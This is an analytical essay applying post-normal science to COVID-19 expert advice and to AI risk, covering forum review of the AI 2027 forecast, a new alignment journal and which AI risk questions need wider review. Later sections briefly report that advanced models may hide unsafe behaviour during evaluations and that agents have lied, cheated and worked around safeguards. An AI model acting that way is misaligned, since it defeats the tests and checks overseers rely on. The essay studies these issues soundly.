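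Critics complained that "510,000 deaths" implies two reliable digits, when Ferguson and colleagues had themselves obtained a range of 410,000 to 550,000 by varying a single input. The critics were right, and the uncertain fatality rate makes the true range even wider. But the modellers had written "approximately", and politicians and journalists were partly responsible for dropping that qualification.

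The manifesto's warning against treating thought experiments as predictions soon proved justified. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When those scenarios did not happen, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting their "predictions" wrong.

Fuller disclosure of uncertainty would not necessarily have prevented this. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his notes that Prime Minister Boris Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A probability distribution is of little use to a decision-maker who has trouble with doubling times. Hallett sensibly recommended training decision-makers in basic scientific and modelling concepts.

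### Long COVID and airborne spread

Patients made one of the clearest contributions from outside official bodies. In February 2020, a mission led by the World Health Organization reported that people with mild cases typically recovered in about two weeks. Many who did not recover compared their symptoms online. In May, the archaeologist Elisa Perego, who was ill herself, coined the name "long COVID". A group of patients with research skills, later called the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, surveyed 640 people that spring. In a larger survey, it recorded 203 symptoms among 3,762 people from 56 countries.

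The group recruited partly through support groups, and only 27 per cent of the people in the larger survey had a positive test. The survey therefore could not show how common long COVID was or which symptoms the virus had caused, which would have required comparison groups. But the patients had shown there was something to study while many doctors were still telling them they were anxious. Like the AIDS activists, they were unusually well equipped, since several already knew how to design a study.

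The dispute over airborne spread was mostly between specialists. On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Physicists and engineers who study aerosols disagreed. Infection-control guidance generally assumed that only particles smaller than five microns could stay in the air, but aerosol scientists knew that considerably larger ones can too. They pointed to a choir rehearsal in Washington State, after which 53 of the 61 people present became ill. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the airborne-infection specialist Donald Milton published an appeal with the support of 239 scientists, and the WHO gradually changed its position during 2021. Britain's official slogan, "Hands, Face, Space" in September 2020, did not include "Fresh Air" until March 2021.

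The case of the aerosol scientists is strong evidence for looking beyond a single discipline. It fits Collins and Evans's rule better than Funtowicz and Ravetz's, however, because the scientists were useful for their relevant experience rather than for having a stake, which everyone had.

### Independent SAGE and false cures

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), Britain's main source of scientific advice in the pandemic, at first kept its membership and minutes secret. In response, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE in spring 2020 to give advice in public. Its members were mostly academics, so it was more a second expert panel than an extended peer community.

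Independent SAGE probably added to the pressure for openness, but it is hard to say how much, because Vallance had himself begun the process of publishing SAGE's work. SAGE released its first papers on 20 March, participants' names on 4 May and all its minutes on 29 May. Independent SAGE also campaigned for eliminating the virus from the United Kingdom, so its audience had to separate its review of the evidence from the policy it favoured. This is close to the problem Friedrichs saw in climate science.

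Other outsiders, including some doctors, did harm by campaigning for the antiparasitic drug ivermectin as a cure. They relied partly on an Egyptian study that reported a dramatic fall in deaths. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, found that the study contained copied text and that some patients had apparently died before it began. A preprint server withdrew it in July 2021. A later trial with 1,358 patients, mostly in Brazil, found no significant benefit. Credentials were a poor guide here, since some doctors promoted the drug and it was a student who found the study's flaws. Lawrence's criticisms were specific enough for other people to check without trusting him.

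Vaccine opponents relied heavily on anecdotes, which count as "extended facts" on Funtowicz and Ravetz's definition. If a million people over 80 were vaccinated, and one in ten people of that age died each year, about 1,900 of them would die within a week of the injection even if it were safe. Their families' stories would be true, but without a comparison group they couldn't show whether the vaccine was harmful. In an experiment with about 8,000 people in Britain and the United States, Sahil Loomba and colleagues found that false claims about vaccines reduced the share who would definitely accept one by about six percentage points. They measured intentions, not vaccinations, but a fall of that size could matter a great deal during an epidemic.

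### What ordinary trials settled

The main rival to the post-normal reading is that fast, conventional science was decisive. Oxford researchers began the RECOVERY trial in March 2020, randomly assigning hospital patients to usual care or one of several treatments. By June they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 41 to 29 per cent among patients on ventilators. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. A doctor treating a few dozen people could hardly have noticed this pattern. The same trial found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted.

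The vaccine trials were just as conventional. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 people either their vaccine or a placebo. The placebo group had 162 cases of COVID-19 and the vaccine group had eight, an efficacy of 95 per cent.

In spring 2020 these questions were urgent and highly uncertain, and the stakes were enormous, so they were post-normal under Funtowicz and Ravetz's either-or rule. The four-part formula excludes them because values were not in dispute, since nearly everyone wanted fewer patients to die. The trials' success is a good reason to prefer the formula.

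The rival reading fits the lockdown less well. No trial could have produced results in time or settled how to weigh deaths against lost schooling. Some questions were partly factual and partly about values. Researchers could have studied how much closing schools slowed the virus by reopening schools in some districts before others, but whether children should bear the harm of closures was a question for parents, teachers and voters as well as epidemiologists.

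British ministers had little help in weighing the economic effects of a lockdown. They had no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that it had no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost in a lockdown, or of the cost of not having one. Yet ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured their responsibility for their own decisions.

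### The inquiry's verdict on expert advice

Overall, Hallett judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality and saw no need for fundamental change. The Government Office for Science had gone further, arguing in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that nobody had presented a convincing alternative. But the advisers had made important mistakes. According to the BBC, key advisers admitted underestimating the speed of transmission, and Vallance said they had been wrong to think they could control the first wave precisely.

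Hallett criticised SAGE for recruiting mainly people its leaders already knew. Modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated its modelling group, and one participant thought this had made the advice less robust. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally gave a level of confidence. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the single agreed view, arguing that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe. Hallett largely accepted this, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and explain the reasons for any uncertainty.

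The inquiry's own use of a model then became controversial. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, reported its finding that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the figure, a 48 per cent reduction, was speculative modelling by Ferguson's team presented as historical fact. They have a point about the precision, because nobody can observe what would have happened under an earlier lockdown. But the size of the effect is plausible. If infections double every five days, there are about 60 per cent fewer of them a week earlier.

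Hallett recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, and routine publication of technical advice. These measures would broaden the range of specialists and let outsiders see their work, but would not give care-home residents or parents a role in reviewing it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had warned that including every representative group would make advisory committees "impossibly large" and leave less time to debate the science.

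The UK Government (2026) promised to refresh its register, but only to "explore" open calls. It also reserved the right to withhold advice if novel aspects of an emergency meant that publishing it might cause harm, and listed the maturity of the advice as a factor to consider. Advice about a new virus is nearly always immature, so a future government could use these exceptions to justify repeating much of the secrecy of early 2020.

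## Online AI safety forums as an extended peer community, 2000–2026

Online forums are probably the closest thing the field of AI safety has to an extended peer community. People have argued about catastrophic AI risk largely on these sites, and often published there instead of in journals. A forum can let anyone comment, while an advisory committee has a limited number of seats, as Chris Whitty pointed out about British pandemic advice.

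### From mailing lists to forums

Few academics took AI risk seriously in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started a mailing list called SL4 to discuss superintelligent machines and other radical technologies. In 2006 he began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he moved his essays to a new community site, LessWrong. The site was officially about human rationality, but many members came to share his fear that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

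The EA Forum opened in 2014 for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. AI risk became one of the forum's main topics. LessWrong's developers launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Writers used online AI safety forums partly because no journal specialised in alignment, machine-learning conferences favoured measurable results, and a post could get useful replies within hours.

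In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from forums, preprint servers and other sources, and used software to group texts with similar content. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields, with their own prominent researchers and ways of communicating. A classifier trained on the collection also found relevant papers that the team had not included. The study usefully maps what people wrote and where, but it was not designed to assess the quality of the research.

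### Votes, moderators and an annual review

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers vote posts and comments up or down. The score, called karma, affects how prominently each site displays them. Members who have earned more karma can cast stronger votes, so established members have more influence. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which lets them reward a good argument for a view they reject.

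LessWrong's moderators check a new user's first post before it goes up. They make many rejected posts public, often with a reason, which journals rarely do. Only invited members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can comment, and a post can have a separate score on each site. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), about the recent pace of AI progress, scored 170 on LessWrong and 57 on the Alignment Forum.

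Every December, LessWrong members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote for the best. A prediction market gave Greenblatt's post a 13 per cent chance of reaching the top fifty.

The annual review is a good idea because some predictions have come true or failed by the time it takes place. Karma is a much weaker check, since a reader can vote for a long technical post without checking any of it. Finding errors mostly depends on someone reading the work closely and commenting in public.

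### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They released the code behind their forecast, invited debate and offered bounties to critics. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts before publication, though some saw only parts. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

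The forecast was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods used "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when it would reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated that the necessary horizon was ten years, while another estimated six weeks.

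They gave a probability of roughly 40 to 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for all future doublings is:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. In June 2025, titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting horizon does not appear in this calculation. The curve would reach infinity on the same date even if today's best AI could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

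The pseudonymous titotal, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, worked through the roughly 300 lines of code in their spare time. The code included a factor for how much AI speeds up AI research, where 1 should mean no effect. The factor was set at 1.1 for 2025, but when titotal ran the calculation backwards, it came out at about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down.

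Other problems concerned how the team had presented its work. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" had not come from the model. In the other method, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates they had estimated separately instead of the curve. One argument for accelerating growth actually counted against it, because companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training them, which made progress between release dates look faster than it was.

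The critique wrongly accused the team of leaving those separately estimated dates out of the write-up, which included them in one of its tables. After learning of this, titotal corrected the post and apologised.

### What the authors revised

Lifland, who had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, replied on the EA Forum within five hours. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped the faulty argument and awarded titotal $500. He first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited his comment to say that they might.

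The team's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, came in December 2025 and traced the odd result for 2022 to a bug. The speed-up factor was supposed to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers, which is about 3.1. Lifland had intended to apply the geometric mean only to the part of each number above 1:

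1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

The code therefore had AI speeding up research too much, too soon. Fixing this moved the median date by about nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller changes by the team, the fix moved the median in Lifland's version of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

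The team kept the superexponential curve and now thought it deserved a weight of more than 45 per cent. It argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon is defined by what people can do. If such an AI is possible, growth must therefore accelerate at some point. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it does not show when the acceleration begins or why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. The critique had fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

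### Whether a flawed model is good enough

The wider dispute was about what such a model is good for. The model's critic objected most to people basing "life decisions" on it. The team replied that people have to make decisions like whether to start law school anyway, and that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

Among other forum members, Ben West asked which better model people should use, and Gregory Lewis read the critique as advice to consider many different models and give this one very little weight. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but defended the use of imperfect models. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title.

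This dispute was about quality in Funtowicz and Ravetz's sense of fitness for purpose. A forecast may be too weak to justify leaving law school but good enough to persuade a government to make contingency plans. But anyone could check the bug, regardless of what they wanted to use the model for.

The exchange compares well with ordinary peer review, in which referees seldom examine code this closely. But it depended on the team publishing its code and on a capable critic having the time to read it. It also came eleven weeks after publication, when the scenario was already famous.

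### What happened to the forecast afterwards

The corrections improved the model, but they may not have made its forecast date more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, because AI coding had improved faster than the team expected.

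In August 2026 the team acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could lead to vastly different predictions. The team added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The team had moved closer to titotal's view of the original method, but not to titotal's scepticism about short timelines.

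METR estimated that the frontier developer Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up as large as METR's estimate a less than 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

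The earlier corrections had moved the forecast more than two years later, and new evidence then moved it most of the way back. This shows that a critic can find faults in a forecast without being able to tell whether its conclusion is right, as Funtowicz and Ravetz's account of untestable models would suggest. The new evidence does not vindicate the original calculation, which did contain a bug.

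The public review continued, and within two weeks Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match the best human experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

### Stakes and local knowledge

The forums do not require credentials, since titotal could correct a prominent forecast without giving a real name. But Funtowicz and Ravetz also wanted people with different stakes and local knowledge to take part.

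In principle anyone can join either community, but surveys of both have found that members are mostly young, male and highly educated. Illustrators who lose work to image generators and people who live beside data centres also have a stake in AI, but they have little reason to join a discussion of doubling times and would probably struggle to follow it.

A fair number of forum members have a valuable kind of local knowledge because they work or have worked for frontier developers. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee, and the 2026 updates used Anthropic surveys that asked staff how much AI speeds up their coding. Outsiders could hardly learn this from published papers. Unlike the Cumbrian sheep farmers, who had no stake in the nuclear industry's success, staff at a frontier developer may own shares in it.

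The forums' narrow membership may affect the quality of their forecasts. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a 2021 LessWrong post by Kokotajlo predicting what 2026 would be like. The technical predictions held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Politics may be harder to predict, as Nardo argued, so this is only weak evidence that the forums need more people who understand politics.

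### The charge of insularity

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety had become an "epistemic community" whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They analysed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made related criticisms of existential risk research.

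The charge matters because agreement among a forum's members is much less informative if the forum mainly attracts people who already agree. Suppose 90 of 100 members think superintelligence is near. If 85 of them thought so before joining, the discussion persuaded at most five of them. But Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community works, and that alone cannot show that its claims about AI are wrong.

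Members reply that they invite criticism and sometimes pay for it, that academic referees also favour famous names, and that some of their organisations hire outside experts as reviewers. The AI 2027 exchange supports the claim that they invite criticism. Titotal's critique scored 286 on the EA Forum, and LessWrong's audio feed, which includes curated posts and any with at least 125 karma, carried a narration of it.

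But titotal was already well known on the forums, and the critique used the same METR data and addressed the same question as the forecast. Members would show more openness by rewarding critics who reject the question, such as those who argue that time horizons are weak evidence of whether AI can replace a researcher. The critique raised this possibility near the end but did not develop it.

Funtowicz and Ravetz were optimistic about the internet in general. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) quotes them as asking that year, "Is the internet to science what the Gutenberg press was to the church?" They thought social media had strengthened the extended peer community much as printing had helped the Reformation. Ravetz had already said something similar about climate bloggers.

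The comparison with the Reformation fits the AI forums in a way that may not have been intended. Printing helped Protestants challenge Rome's authority, but they soon had their own churches, clergy and doctrines. Forum writers likewise avoided journal referees, then acquired moderators, weighted votes and a forum where only invited members can post.

### The Alignment journal

In 2026 a group of researchers from this community announced a peer-reviewed journal, Alignment. They thought that forums lacked a recognised way to certify quality and that readers' attention often followed fashion. Existing journals and conferences were slow and often lacked suitable referees for theoretical work on alignment. The group plans to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewers' abstract with each accepted paper, explaining who should read the paper and what its limitations are.

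The editors also plan to use AI before review to look for errors that an editor can check, and to find suitable reviewers, including people in neighbouring fields whom they do not know. Reviewers might also receive an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own, so that it does not influence their first judgment.

Two conference trials suggest this could help. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers that went to full review received an AI review with no score or recommendation, for less than $1 each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. About 47 per cent of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to find, and 49 per cent said it had missed problems that people would catch. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation.

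At another conference, ICLR 2025, an AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. Both trials mainly measured what people thought of the reviews. Unlike the *BMJ* trial, neither inserted known errors, so they provide less evidence of how many faults the AI missed. AI has also improved considerably since then.

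Using AI to review research on AI risk creates an unusual conflict of interest. A company's model, or a competitor's, might review a paper arguing that the company's model deceives its users. The conflict hardly matters when the AI points to a wrong equation, because an editor can check the equation. It would matter more if editors let AI settle disputes between authors and reviewers, an idea that interests them.

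The journal would broaden review mainly by adding more kinds of specialist. It also plans to start with foundational research, so it would probably not review a forecast like AI 2027, and volunteers would still have to check such forecasts.

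## Which AI risk questions are post-normal, 2018–2026

Calling all of AI risk post-normal may be too broad, because some of its questions can be checked. For example, anyone could check titotal's finding that AI 2027's code gave an odd result for 2022, even though nobody could check in 2025 whether the scenario's date for superintelligence was right.

### Kuziemski's claim and a later code

In 2018 Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, applied the post-normal label to AI as a whole. In his Gulf Times article *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, he noted that predictions of AI's effects ranged from minor disruption of the job market to human extinction. Across 19 studies, forecasts of worldwide job losses varied from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Kuziemski concluded that policy "cannot afford to wait for science to catch up", and recommended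 the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to protect people or the environment. He also wanted governments to put the burden of responsibility on the people who create algorithms.

The range of forecasts shows that AI's effects were hard to predict, but it doesn't distinguish job losses from extinction. Economists can count lost jobs afterwards and improve their next forecast, which would be impossible after extinction. The precautionary principle doesn't separate the two either, since nearly every new technology lacks proof that it is harmless.

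The more recent *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research only. The code is meant to make the evidence for a safety claim clear enough for independent reviewers and affected communities to contest, not to certify that a system is safe. The role for affected communities resembles that of an extended peer community, although Navaie draws mainly on safety-critical engineering and research on how science works. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small and Navaie scored it alone, but the 95 per cent confidence interval still puts the share of papers citing such a check below 28 per cent.

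Funtowicz has continued to work mainly on subjects other than AI risk. In *Post-Normal Science and Citizen Science*, De Marchi and Funtowicz (2026) discuss which policy questions suit the framework, with a case study from environmental health.

### Five questions on the diagram

The table roughly classifies five questions about AI. A question counts as post-normal here only if it meets all four of Funtowicz and Ravetz's conditions, because their looser either-or rule would include the COVID-19 drug trials, which ordinary science handled very well.

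| Question | Systems uncertainties | Decision stakes | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a model score on a fixed test? | Low | Low | Applied science |
| Does a model help novices do dangerous biology? | Moderate | High, with little dispute over values | Professional consultancy |
| Is a named frontier model safe to release? | Moderate to high | High, with conflicting purposes | Post-normal science, for the most capable models |
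| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Very high | Very high | Post-normal science |
| Should anyone cap how far AI may exceed human ability? | High, and partly ethical | Very high | Post-normal science |

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, is an example of a fixed test. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, compared with 25 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating. Specialists can find the faulty questions by checking each question. The uncertainty is technical, and little depends on the score by itself.

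A benchmark score matters more when a company uses it as evidence of safety. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, observes that frontier developers justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. If a model fails at fairly easy laboratory problems, it probably can't guide someone through harder ones. Once a model solves nearly every problem, the test no longer provides this reassurance, though a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

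Researchers can test by experiment whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes giving novices a simulated version of the main steps in an attack, with or without access to a model. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 with it, the model has doubled their success rate. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of novices in a real laboratory.

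Someone still has to choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and decide how much time and training a realistic attacker would have. An experienced virologist can make these judgments much as a surgeon judges a difficult case, so the question belongs in professional consultancy. The stakes are enormous, but the parties mostly disagree about facts, since hardly anyone wants novices to be able to make a biological weapon.

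### Whether a model is safe to release

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk is acceptable. The last of these is not a technical question, and people often disagree about it without realizing they do.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) gives an example that predates frontier models. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition tool by comparing members of Congress with public arrest photos. The tool falsely matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the tool was unsafe for uses like policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task.

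Researchers could measure the false matches at each threshold and find out which threshold police forces really use. These results would not settle whether Amazon is responsible when customers ignore its advice, or how many wrongful stops are acceptable to catch a criminal. Dobbe and colleagues reasonably conclude that people who build such systems need ways to hear dissent from those affected.

The technical parts of a release decision are also harder than they look. Navaie points out that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't do something, even when people try to make it. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at the 95 per cent level comes from:

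(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers would therefore need about three million failure-free tests to show that a model fails less than once in a million requests. This requirement resembles Weinberg's eight billion mice, except that running millions of tests on a model is feasible. But the calculation works only if the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask, and Navaie notes that the range of possible requests is effectively unlimited.

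*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems into three groups: lack of scientific consensus, AI company practices that fit badly with established risk management, and failures to do what everyone agrees should be done. Problems in the last group don't need a new kind of science. If a company skips a test that its own policy requires, outsiders only need to find out and object, as they might have done before several of the industrial disasters that Funtowicz and Ravetz discussed.

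Whether a risk question is post-normal also depends on the model. A small update to a translation system may need only routine tests, even if its maker calls it a new release. For the most capable models, the facts are uncertain, competitors are pressing ahead, and the people who benefit may not be the ones exposed to the risk. Funtowicz thinks excluding outsiders from a debate about quality helps least when ethical questions are prominent and every research technique is open to criticism, and both conditions hold for these models.

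### The probability of extinction

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and concluded that the scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. In Funtowicz and Ravetz's terms, this uncertainty is epistemological. Bareis and colleagues wanted regulators to pay more attention to how companies build and use AI now, and less to the worst possible outcome.

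Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but their review included only peer-reviewed papers, found in a September 2024 search. It therefore left out most of the forum discussion, including any good arguments it contained, so a weak journal literature is poor evidence that the risk is small.

"Neither proved nor disproved" also describes the whole scenario more accurately than it describes the parts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. People now do all three. Cotra adds that there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task. This evidence removes some of the old reasons for thinking the scenario impossible,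 but it doesn't give a probability of extinction, and later estimates of that probability need to be checked separately.

### A cap on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI continues to improve. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

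Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair as the proposal stands, because a limit without a value restricts nobody. The proposal could still restrict companies if they agreed on a value and let someone else enforce it.

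Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

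perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate this, so measuring perplexity is applied science, as long as companies use the same text.

It is less clear whether perplexity is a good basis for a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure, and quotes a commentator from METR who thinks it is better than measuring computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining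 loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretraining, put its money into reinforcement learning, and produce a much more capable model with the same official score. Specialists can study how often this would happen and look for a better measure.

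A perfect measure would not settle where to put the limit. Suppose everyone agreed that the next model would double the pace of medical research but had a one in a thousand chance of escaping human control. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably want it built and a healthy parent might reasonably oppose it, even though they agree on the science. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this when they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

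Companies are already making related decisions. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and nobody outside the company chose the length of either delay.

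### What climate scientists did not have to deal with

Funtowicz and Ravetz developed much of their advice around environmental problems, and not all of it applies to AI. Carbon dioxide has the same physical properties now as in 1896, when Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human emissions would warm the planet, but AI changes within months. Cotra describes a METR trial which found that early 2025 AI tools seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants left or changed which tasks they did to avoid doing their normal work without AI. The first result may have been correct for the early 2025 tools, but people soon wanted to know about newer ones.

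The companies that make AI also hold much of the evidence. The Russell review rebuilt the disputed temperature record from public data in two days, but outsiders can't rebuild OpenAI's perplexity figures because they don't have its unreleased models. Kaplan says that companies rarely share this kind of data, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to share the figures because competitors could learn from them where it stood.

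Unlike a thermometer, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model will behave the same way in use.

Navaie adds that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than safe ones. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive and always passes, while safe models pass 95 per cent of the time. The probability that a model is deceptive, given that it passed, is:

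0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.105

A pass raises the probability only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The test's main fault is that it provides almost no evidence, and a panel of residents would learn no more from it than a panel of specialists. Widening the peer community doesn't help here unless somebody in it can suggest a better test or knows how the model behaves outside tests.

### Cotra and Price on standards of evidence

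If evidence about AI goes out of date so quickly, governments might need to act on weaker evidence than they usually require. Cotra takes this argument seriously but is wary of it. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. Strict rules of evidence protect science against bias and conflicts of interest, but they also make it slow. By her estimate, scientists took about eighty years after Arrhenius to reach something like a consensus on global warming. She writes that a similar delay with AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

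Cotra nevertheless suspects looser standards would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation. The pandemic gives this fear some support. Advocates of ivermectin also claimed there was no time to wait for better trials, and a government that had lowered its standards for AI forecasters would have found it harder to refuse them.

Cotra hopes that scientists can reach a consensus on AI much faster than they did on tobacco or climate, because rapid progress gives them a lot to study. This seems plausible for general findings, such as the finding that agents sometimes work around safeguards, because researchers can recheck them in each new model. It is less plausible for a verdict on one model, because the model may be obsolete before anyone has replicated the tests.

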